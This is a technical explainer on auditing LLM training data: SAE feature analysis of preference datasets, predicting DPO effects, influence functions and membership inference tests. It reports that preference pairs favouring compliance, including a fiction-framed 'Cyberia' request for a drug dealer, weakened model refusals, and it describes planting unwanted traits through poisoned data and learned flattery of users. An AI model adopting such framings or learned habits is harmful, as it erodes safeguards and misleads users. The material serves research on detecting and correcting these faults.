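As a test, the researchers hid ten generated texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten were in Croatian with lots of emoji, and others discussed baseball rules in slang. The SAE method recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the same thousand texts did not find them reliably, and its results changed when the texts were shuffled.

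The method also found a real oddity in the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model. In a sample of 10,000 examples, features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts correlated with a feature for hope in the answers. Many of the maths answers contained "I hope it is correct", a phrase that the data's creators had asked for when generating them. Tulu 3 had learned to write the phrase, even in answers to some coding problems that had several parts and featured a character. The language-model baseline missed this correlation. Counting repeated phrases would probably have found the phrase, but not the kinds of prompt that trigger it.

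When Jiang and colleagues compared several models at once, the SAE method used 3.5 million tokens, while two language-model methods used 25.3 and 27.5 million. The SAE method uses fewer tokens because it processes each answer once and reuses the result in every comparison. This doesn't necessarily mean a lower price, because the SAE method needs a 70-billion-parameter model to read the text. A judge model confirmed a larger share of the SAE method's findings than of the other methods' findings in these comparisons, and a similar share in simpler ones.

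About 4,000 of the SAE's features had no label, possibly because Goodfire, which trained it, had removed many features related to harmful content. Anyone searching a dataset for harmful examples should check for gaps like this first.

### What reviewers reward

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied seven preference datasets. They embedded both answers in each pair, subtracted one embedding from the other, and trained a much smaller SAE, with only 32 features, on the differences. About four features were active for each pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which answer has more of the property. The embeddings come from a separate model, so the method doesn't require activations from the model being trained.

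A language model described each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strong. Another model then used the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if those labels correlated significantly with its values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. The researchers then estimated each feature's effect on the reviewers' choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell\right)$$

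Here $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the answers, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The coefficient $\beta_j$ therefore measures the feature's effect when the answers are the same length.

| Dataset | Property of an answer | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
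| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

HH-RLHF's reviewers voted against answers that went along with harmful requests, while LMArena's users voted against refusals. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory preferences.

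The sustainability result shows why someone has to read the examples. Three-quarters of the reviewers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the result. Sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question in the pairs, but a model trained on them could still learn to avoid the subject where it matters.

The features predicted reviewers' choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. The features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues left out maths and coding questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. This makes the method a poor way to find out whether reviewers preferred wrong answers.

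The researchers corrected the LMArena data by reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original data, with no clear loss on other skills. Guessing would score 25%, so the original data had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers. An ordinary text classifier can also find refusals once someone suspects a problem with them, so the SAE helped here mainly by prompting that suspicion.

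### Predicting what training will change

Reviewers' preferences don't show how much a model will learn from them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. The researchers work with Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the results because, according to its *Predictive Data Debugging*, it is building the method into a product called Silico.

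They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. They then trained it on the pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

One behaviour can involve many SAE features, so the researchers grouped features that tend to fire together into 814 clusters. For pair $i$ and feature $g$, let $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ be the shares of tokens on which the feature fires in the chosen and rejected answers. The score for cluster $R_m$ is

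$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g}>0.01]-\mathbf{1}[r_{i,g}>0.01]\right)$$

It is positive when more of the cluster's features appear in the chosen answer. The researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by topic, using the features found in either answer. Sorting them by the difference between the answers would have built the result into the groups. For each group $B_k$, they then calculated

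$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{mean}_{i\in B_k}(u_{i,m}) - \text{mean}_{i\notin B_k}(u_{i,m})$$

Subtracting the average for all other pairs removes effects that run through the whole dataset, such as longer chosen answers.

With 814 clusters and 512 groups, there are about 417,000 combinations, so many will look interesting by chance. The software keeps combinations whose effect has the same direction in both halves of the data, but a combination with no real effect would pass that check about half the time. Ranking the combinations by the smaller of their two effects protects better against chance results.

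A second version of the method starts from a type of prompt and identifies which features distinguish the chosen answers to it. It can find habits that appear only in a narrow context.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

The main result compares, for each cluster of features, the difference between chosen and rejected answers in the data with how much the cluster's presence in the model's own answers changed after DPO. The difference in the data accounted for 90% of the variation in that change (R² = 0.9). For the version that starts from types of prompt, R² was 0.58.

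This is good evidence that the data predicts broad changes in the model's answers, but it doesn't mean the method predicts 90% of new behaviours. The prompts came from Dolci, and the same SAE measured both the data and the answers, so the result doesn't show how well the predictions hold on unfamiliar prompts or whether the clusters' labels describe the behaviour correctly.

Some correlation is also expected, because DPO pushes a model towards the chosen answers. Counting simple properties of the text, such as formatting and common phrases, would give a useful baseline. Other researchers can run that comparison because Dolci and Llama are public, although the paper's main text and appendix give different layers and training data for the SAE.

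### Pairs that weakened refusals

The method found groups of pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Many requests were framed as fiction. One, set in a world called "Cyberia" where ordinary ethics didn't apply, was to find a dealer who could supply a substance in discreet packaging.

Separate safety tests confirmed the prediction. After DPO, Llama's rate of harmful responses rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. The rate also rose in two OLMo models trained on Dolci and in a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model trained on different preference data. These tests don't depend on the SAE, so they are stronger evidence of a real problem than the R².

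### Four ways to correct the training

Suppose the shop's staff tended to choose replies with emoji, and the shop doesn't want its assistant to learn that habit.

- **Filtering** removes the pairs that teach the habit, or excludes only the emoji tokens from training.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to use emoji during training and removes it afterwards. The instruction already makes emoji likely, so training has less need to change the model's default behaviour.
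- **Steering** does the same with a vector. Adding an emoji vector during training makes those replies more likely, and the developer removes it before release.
- **Reward shaping** changes how much each pair counts, using a score for the habit in each answer.

For reward shaping, the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\Delta_\theta + \lambda\,(s^+ - s^-)\right)$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ measures how far training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The scores $s^+$ and $s^-$ measure the habit in the chosen and rejected answers, and β and λ set the strength of the two terms.

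At the start of training, $\Delta_\theta$ is zero, and the pair's influence is proportional to $\sigma(-\lambda(s^+-s^-))$. Without shaping, this value is 0.5. If the chosen reply has more emoji and the added term is 2, the value falls to 0.12, so the pair has about a quarter of its usual influence. If the rejected reply has more emoji and the term is −2, the value rises to 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore train the model toward the opposite habit as well as cancel the unwanted one.

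Bhalla and colleagues used filtering and reward shaping to restore refusals. Each cell below shows the rate of harmful responses, then the share of harmless requests the model answered.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
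| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

The researchers favour reward shaping, which reduced harmful responses the most. But on three of the four models, it made the model answer fewer harmless requests than before DPO. Filtering out 5% of the pairs brought harmful responses down to the original level or below on every model, with a smaller loss of helpfulness. Filtering looks like the better choice for undoing the damage, while reward shaping suits a developer who wants a stricter model. Both kept general accuracy within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO.

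The other two methods were less dependable. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals. Steering the chosen answers worked well on Llama but lowered the Tulu model's rate of harmful responses only from 19.7% to 17.9%. Steering the rejected answers instead lowered that rate to 8.8%.

### Planting goblins in the data

In a controlled test, the researchers altered about 5% of the examples at both stages of training to teach Llama an unwanted trait, such as cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. The model trained to mention goblins did so in about half of its answers to a set of reasoning and maths problems.

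All four corrections reduced the planted traits. Removing individual tokens worked less well for traits that affect a whole answer, such as overconfidence, than for goblins, which appear as specific words.

The paper's experiment supports Goodfire's claim that its method can fix a known fault, but not its claim that the method can find one. The researchers knew which traits they had planted, and built a direction for each one from separate labelled examples. To test discovery, they would have to give the altered data to someone who didn't know what was in it. Goblins would be a poor trait to plant for that test, because a word count would find them.

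### Faults that remained after correction

The researchers had much less success with four habits that appeared only in particular contexts. They tested each one on 100 prompts.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best correction | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Praise for users' physics questions | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
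| Naming the benchmark a question describes | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Features of an odd genre of fan fiction | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |

The physics prompts contained nonsense equations, and a judge model rated how much each answer praised the user. Scores on general flattery tests barely changed after DPO, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed this. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

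The best correction for the links was to remove the 9,732 pairs that a plain text search found with web addresses in the chosen answer. This worked better than reward shaping based on activations, but it prevented only 15% of the increase in links, so most of the increase must have come from something else in the data. The pairs that show a habit most clearly aren't necessarily the ones that cause it, which is a reason to trace the behaviour again after training.

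Bhalla and colleagues suggest that these habits are tied to broader ones, such as a tendency to praise users. Their experiments on formatting support this. When they tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds often became rarer too. Corrections based on SAE features had fewer such side effects but also removed less formatting overall.

### Comparison with a language model that reads the data

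Goodfire's method uses an SAE to measure what is in a dataset, but what a model will learn from that data still has to be predicted. Goodfire therefore overstates the difference when it argues that its method directly measures what a model will learn, while a language model reading the dataset has to guess. Goodfire gives no measured comparison between the two approaches.

Movva and colleagues compare their method with prompting a language model to explain reviewers' choices. Their method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including LMArena's bias against refusals, which the other method missed. But they note that Zeng and colleagues (2025) had found, by prompting language models and grouping the results, that many LMArena votes conflict with safety. So reading the text can reveal the same problem if the procedure is good enough.

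Reading a small sample isn't enough to find rare faults. Many of the prompt types in Dolci each make up only about 0.1% of the pairs, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one example of each. Having a language model read every pair may be affordable. If each pair has 1,000 tokens and the model costs $1 per million tokens, reading all 260,000 pairs would cost about $260, plus the cost of writing and grouping the descriptions. Reading the shop's 10,000 pairs would cost about $10, so the shop should start by having a language model read them all and try an SAE only if it suspects that the model missed something.

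## Tracing a behaviour to the training examples behind it

When cleaning the data doesn't remove a behaviour, as with Llama's invented links, the developer still has to find the examples that caused it. The most direct way is to retrain the model without the suspect examples and see whether the behaviour goes away.

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on 10,000 past customer chats, and the assistant starts saying the returns limit is 30 days. To measure each chat's effect exactly, the shop would have to retrain the assistant 10,000 times, leaving out a different chat each time. Tests that retrain on random subsets of the training data need fewer runs, but still hundreds, according to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the effect of leaving out a chat.

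### From retraining to a formula

Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, set out the derivation. They give one training example, $z_i$, a small extra weight ε in the average loss over all $N$ examples:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L(z_j,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_i,\theta)\right]$$

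Here θ stands for the model's parameters. At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. The extra weight tilts the loss slightly, and the minimum moves to where the slope is zero again. How far it moves depends on the Hessian, $H$, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

Let $f$ be the quantity under investigation, such as the log-probability of the answer "30 days". The chain rule then gives the influence of the example:

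$$I_f(z_i) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

Deleting the example changes its weight by $-1/N$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-I_f/N$.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with one parameter, θ, which it outputs as a number of days. Four training texts give the limit as 14, 14, 14 and 30, and the loss for each is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$. Training sets θ to the average, 18. The second derivative is 1, so $H=1$. The text with 30 has a gradient of 18 − 30 = −12, so its influence on the output is 12. The formula predicts that deleting it will change the output by −12/4 = −3 days, to 15, but retraining gives 14. The estimate falls short because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in a text's weight, and deleting one of four texts is a large change. With 1,000 texts, the predicted change would be off by about 0.1%.

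The error is larger when several texts are deleted together. The formula predicts that deleting any one of the three texts with 14 will raise the output by 1 day. Adding the three predicted increases gives an output of 21 days, but a model trained only on the remaining text would output 30. Influence scores can therefore understate the effect of many similar examples, just as removing passages one at a time hides the effect of duplicates in a prompt.

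### What makes large models difficult

The Hessian $H$ of a model with eight billion parameters has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The loss may then be flat in some directions, so $H$ has no inverse, or curve downwards, so the formula no longer describes a minimum. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small number λ to every diagonal entry. But *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that such fixes change what the formula estimates, so it no longer corresponds to retraining without the example. The paper adds that retraining is a noisy target, because its result depends partly on chance.

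Most chat models have also gone through several stages of training, and the basic formula covers only one. If the shop's assistant learned the 30-day limit in pretraining, scores for the 10,000 chats can't identify the source.

### Approximating the Hessian

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, use the same approximation, which works as follows:

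1. Replace the Hessian with a similar matrix, built from gradients, that never curves downwards.
2. Ignore interactions between layers, which leaves one block for each layer.
3. Treat a layer's inputs, $a$, as independent of the gradients at its outputs, $s$. The block then splits into two much smaller matrices:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes ss^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[ss^\top\right]$$

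4. Rescale the result to match the measured spread of the gradients. This is the eigenvalue correction, and the version without it is K-FAC.

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 34 million in total.

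Bao and colleagues compared the EK-FAC approximation with a slower, more exact solver on a model with about 1.6 million parameters. EK-FAC's rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the solver's, compared with 0.22 for a plain dot product of gradients. After 70 minutes of preparation, EK-FAC scored 500 candidates in 3.6 seconds, while the solver took 914 seconds. EK-FAC and the solver estimate the same formula, so this comparison doesn't test whether the formula predicts the result of retraining.

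### Following influence through fine-tuning

Bao and colleagues also extend the formula to a model that has been through pretraining and then fine-tuning. They assume that the fine-tuned weights stay close to the pretrained ones, and represent this with a penalty of strength α on the distance between them. In two pairs of public models, that distance was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weights. Leaving out a constant factor, the influence of a pretraining example $z$ is

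$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^{\top}\left(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I\right)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta_{\text{pt}})$$

where "pt" marks pretraining and "ft" fine-tuning. Read from right to left, the example shifts the pretrained weights, fine-tuning passes on part of the shift, and the result changes $f$.

Computing a gradient for every pretraining document would take as much computation as another full pass of training. Bao and colleagues therefore score only documents whose embeddings are close to the question's. On a fact-finding test with a 560-million-parameter model, the two-stage formula ranked supporting sentences higher than the one-stage formula did, as long as the damping was light. It also beat BM25, a standard keyword search that gives rare words more weight, but was still far from perfect.

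In one example, the model Dolly generated the claim that fortune cookies came from China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score said that they were not a Chinese tradition and described a similar cookie from Kyoto. The search had already limited the candidates to texts resembling the question, so the article's relevance is weak evidence that the score works. The article also contradicts the claim, so it can't be the source in the ordinary sense.

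### Avoiding the Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with a covariance:

$$\text{BIF}(z_i,f) = -\text{Cov}\left(L(z_i,w),\, f(w)\right)$$

The software changes the weights, $w$, in many small, noisy steps, keeping them near their trained values. At each step it records the loss on the training example and the value of $f$. If $f$ is the loss on a question and the two losses rise and fall together, the example probably helps with that question. In the one-parameter model, this method also predicts that deleting the text with 30 will lower the output by 3 days.

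On a small image classifier, Kreer and colleagues' method predicted the results of retraining on random subsets of the training data about as well as EK-FAC, but it did worse on a 14-million-parameter language model. On the largest language models they tested, it was about 100 times faster for a small set of questions, but they didn't check those scores by retraining, so the method's accuracy on large language models is still unknown.

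Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the question and ask how learning the output would affect the training data. They make two copies of the model, train one to make the output $\hat x$ more likely and the other to make it less likely, then score each training example $x$ by the difference in its loss:

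$$I(x;\hat x) = \left|L(x,\theta_-) - L(x,\theta_+)\right|$$

This requires only a loss for each training example, not a gradient. Because of the absolute value, a high score can't show whether the example made the output more or less likely.

To test the rankings, Berdoz and colleagues trained the original model for one step on the top examples and measured how much the probability of the output changed. On models trained on Wikipedia text, BM25 did better with only the top example, and the bidirectional method did better with three or more. But the test favours the bidirectional method because it measures nearly the same thing as that method's score. For small steps, and ignoring a rescaling of the gradients, training on an example affects the output as much as training on the output affects the example. Retraining without the bidirectional method's top examples also raised the loss on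 the output more than retraining without the rival methods' top examples. This is better evidence, but the experiment covered only four generated sentences.

### Stating a fact and changing an answer

An old policy page in the training data may state the shop's 30-day limit, but thousands of other shops' pages with the same limit may have done more to make the model say "30". A fact-checker might want the page that states the limit, while an engineer trying to correct the model needs the examples that changed its answer.

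*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compares training documents that state a fact with those that influence a model's answer about it. Even for the largest model tested, a training step on documents that stated the fact changed the answer's probability much less than a step on documents chosen by an influence method. As models improved, the influential documents stated the fact more often.

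Jiao and colleagues' benchmark gives the clearest demonstration. In one test, they fine-tuned models on sentences stating known facts, mixed with irrelevant ones. In another, they replaced some answers with false ones, such as "Canada" for "Italy", which makes the right examples harder to find by matching words. They then deleted each method's ten top-ranked examples (ten per altered answer in the second test) and retrained. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, where "found" means ranked in the top 50. A lower rate after a deletion means the deleted examples mattered more.

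| Method | Supporting sentences found | Correct answers after deletion | Altered examples found | False answers after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 86.6% | 39.3% | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Activation similarity | 37.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Gradient similarity | 25.7% | – | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 3.6% | 29.3% | 49.1% | 23.0% |

Activation similarity compares the model's final-layer activations for two texts. Gradient similarity compares their gradients, which is equivalent to an influence function with no Hessian. LESS also corrects for the usual size of each gradient. LESS found almost none of the supporting sentences, yet deleting the examples it selected damaged the model's knowledge more than deleting those selected by BM25. In the test with false answers, activation and gradient similarity found the same share of altered examples, but deleting the examples selected by gradient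 similarity nearly eliminated the false answers.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Jiao and colleagues report no control that deleted random examples. Their test questions were ones to which the original model always gave the intended false answer, so some of the fall would probably follow any retraining. On a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, deleting the examples chosen by either method left about 13% of answers false. More elaborate mathematics didn't reliably help. On Llama-3.2-1B, EK-FAC took ten times as long as gradient similarity and left more false answers, 14.8% compared with 10.2%.

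Sindlinger and colleagues instead tested the effect of removing sentences that state a fact from the training data. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia, with and without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, unless the name was very common. Accuracy on the facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter probably missed some statements of the facts, but the model must also have learned or guessed many answers from other text.

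They then looked at facts that the model learned only when those sentences were present. Among the ten texts that K-FAC ranked highest for each fact, 19% contained both names and 66% contained just one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, including some texts already counted in the other two groups. The researchers attribute the fragments' high ranking to a rescaling step that gives very short texts too much weight, so a surprising result may be an artefact.

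For grammar, K-FAC's precision ranged from 30% to 86% on the largest model, depending on the construction. BM25 reached 100% for sentences with words like "himself", because it could match the word. Influence methods are more useful when the relevant examples don't look like the test sentence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studied grammatical constructions that models can partly learn from sentences that don't contain them. Removing the most influential of those sentences lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. Checking the attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models were small.

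### Finding the source of invented facts

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) focuses on finding documents that support an answer. Language models wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. The researchers trained nine models on these articles, asked the models about the articles, and tried to trace each answer to its article.

The test was designed to stop a search from succeeding by matching words. Paraphrases stated an article's facts in different words and counted as correct sources. "Anti-documents" kept an article's subject, names and much of its wording, but removed or changed the facts that answered the questions. Some questions also used role-play, irrelevant filler or indirect phrasing. The table shows how often a correct source appeared in the top ten.

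| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| With irrelevant filler | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| With substituted words | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

SteerFuse combines text similarity with a score based on the model's activations. About 96% of the gain from combining them came from text similarity, so the activations added little. ScoringModel is a ranker trained on answers whose sources were known. It can use activations, text embeddings or both, so its lead doesn't measure what activations add. A team using it would also need its own training pairs.

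The benchmark didn't include influence functions, and Li and colleagues caution that a high rank doesn't prove a document caused an answer. Inventing the facts lets researchers know which article is the right one, but it also removes a difficulty of real data, where a model may have learned the same fact from thousands of pages.

### When the behaviour is easy to describe

If the shop suspects a particular kind of bad example, an ordinary classifier may find it more reliably. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. On Llama-3.1-8B, activation similarity scored 0.989, the text classifier Wildguard 0.827 and LESS 0.627. When they added conversations in which a model refused a harmful request, activation similarity fell to 0.585 and LESS to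 0.372, because both misclassified the refusals as unsafe answers. Wildguard's score barely changed, at 0.817.

Jiao and colleagues also retrained the models without the 30 examples that each method ranked highest, and the results show how noisy such checks can be. On one set of harmful prompts, the harmful-answer rate was 40.7% after training with the unsafe examples, 32.0% after training without any of them, and 22.7% after removing only the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest. It's unlikely that a partial clean-up really works better than a complete one. On another set, removing the 30 examples that activation similarity ranked highest raised the rate from 60% to 74%.

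### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Luo and colleagues tested whether deleting examples has the effect that the formula predicts. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions, such as when AI will take over the world. They selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking, then retrained four models with those examples deleted or counted twice. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the formula predicted.

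Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. Rewriting them as statements declining to answer made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as attempts to answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find useful places to intervene. That seems right, but finding where to intervene is different from explaining the original behaviour. If deleting an example changes nothing but rewriting it has a strong effect, that effect shows only what the model can learn from the new answer. The shop could use the ranking to choose which chats to correct, but the ranking doesn't show that those chats caused the mistake.

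### An order of work

1. **Check the earlier model.** Ask the model from before fine-tuning the same questions. If it already gives 30 days, the 10,000 chats probably aren't the original cause.
2. **Search the text.** Use keywords, embeddings and a language model that reads the candidates. A search for English prompts with replies in other languages would have found the faulty pairs behind Claude's Russian replies.
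3. **Rank by influence.** Score the search results together with a random sample of the other chats, because a text search can miss causes that look unrelated. Gradient similarity is a sensible first choice, since it is much cheaper than EK-FAC and did at least as well in several of Jiao and colleagues' tests. Choose the method in advance. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.
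4. **Retrain without the suspects.** Delete similar examples as a group, and repeat the training with several random seeds. Compare the results with runs that leave out equally many random examples.

Retraining is practical when the suspect examples are in a small fine-tuning set. Jiao and colleagues needed about 24 GPU-hours to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model on roughly 10,000 conversations. At that rate, four runs without the suspect examples and four with randomly chosen examples removed would take about 192 GPU-hours.

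If the suspect examples are in the pretraining data, the developer can retrain a much smaller model without them, though a small model may not show the same behaviour. The developer can also train the finished model for one step on the examples and check whether the answer becomes more likely. An increase shows that the examples can push the model towards the answer now, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model wouldn't have learned it without them.

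## Testing claims about what a model was trained on

A developer that holds the training data can search it and retrain without the suspect examples. Outsiders often have to establish what the data contained. A publisher might claim that a model was trained on its articles. A developer might claim that its model was never trained on a benchmark's questions. A regulator might want proof that a model was trained on exactly the dataset its developer declared.

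Membership tests address the first claim. They estimate whether a text was in a model's training data (a member) or not (a non-member). Training on a text makes the model give it a higher probability, so the simplest test scores a text $x$ by the average log-probability of its $T$ tokens:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Predictable text can score highly even if the model didn't train on it. The shop's returns policy, for example, resembles thousands of others. A variant called Min-K% averages the probabilities of only the least probable tokens. A stronger correction subtracts the text's score on a reference model that didn't train on it, since predictable text scores highly on both models. These tests need token probabilities, which many closed models don't supply. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) proposes a way to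 estimate them.

### Tests that detected the date

Many membership tests looked successful because of how researchers chose the non-members. In the WikiMIA benchmark, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from 2023 onwards. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested a classifier that used only the words in each article, without access to the model. It caught 94.7% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, far better than any membership test on that benchmark. A similar classifier found strong differences between members and non-members in all six datasets that *SoK* (2024) examined.

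*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) avoided this problem by using the order of the training data. Pythia's developers shuffled the data before training, so at any checkpoint, the text already used and the text still to come are alike in date and style. Classifiers given only the text scored between 0.490 and 0.505 AUROC at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is chance, which confirms that the comparison is fair. Wang and colleagues then ran six published membership tests on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than chance.

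### What a good reference model adds

Those six tests didn't use reference models trained for the purpose. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 reference models for each test, each on a different random half of the data. For models that went through their data once, AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, so membership does have a detectable effect. Repetition strengthened the effect, with AUROC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when a 44-million-parameter model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

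Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a randomised experiment on a real training recipe. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with the chosen documents inserted. The original run, released by the Allen Institute for AI, used the same data in the same order without these documents, so it served as a nearly perfect reference. The table covers the 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents in which the chosen document was inserted once.

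| Reference for the comparison | AUROC for one document | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.519 | – |
| The published checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A run with the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The original run | 0.767 | 13 |

A test with an AUROC of 0.767 still gives poor evidence about a single document. The test detected only 3.8% of members at a threshold that flagged 1% of non-members. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. The test did better on short Stack Exchange posts, detecting 52% of members when the researchers set a separate threshold for them. Repetition also helped. The test detected about 79% of arXiv papers inserted eight times, although this estimate comes from only about 100 pairs.

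Combining documents works much better. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{d}\right)^2$$

where $d$ is the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation. It was 0.71 here, which gives 12.3, or 13 pairs.

But the pairs have to be well matched. ArXiv papers that the researchers never inserted still gained 0.042 in log-probability per token, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. The effect of inserting a paper was only 0.023. A newspaper that compared its articles with a poorly matched control group could get a positive result from a model that had trained only on similar articles. Unpublished drafts wouldn't be a safe control either, because editors don't choose at random what to publish. A publisher could instead write pairs of similar articles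 and flip a coin to decide which one in each pair to release.

In a copyright case, the developer's own data records would be much stronger evidence than any of these scores. Long passages that the model reproduces word for word are also persuasive, though they might have come from a copy on another site. A paired test of a collection could support such evidence if the control is sound. A high score for one article would be weak evidence. A low score doesn't clear the developer either, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership scores and how easily they could extract a text.

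### Naming works with a controlled error rate

A copyright claimant usually needs a list of works. Strike 3 Holdings, for example, accuses Meta of infringing at least 2,396 of its films. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025; published at ICML 2026) describes a method, PTDI, for producing a list while limiting the expected share of false entries.

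1. Collect $n$ texts that the model can't have trained on, and score them and the $m$ candidates with any membership test. Here a lower score, $S$, means that a text looks more like a member.
2. Give each candidate $j$ a p-value, based on how many of the unseen texts look at least as much like members:

$$p_j = \frac{1+\#\{i: S_i \le S_j\}}{n+1}$$

3. Estimate the share of candidates that are members, $\hat\pi$. Non-members' p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while members' tend to be small, so the density of p-values near 1 indicates the share of non-members.
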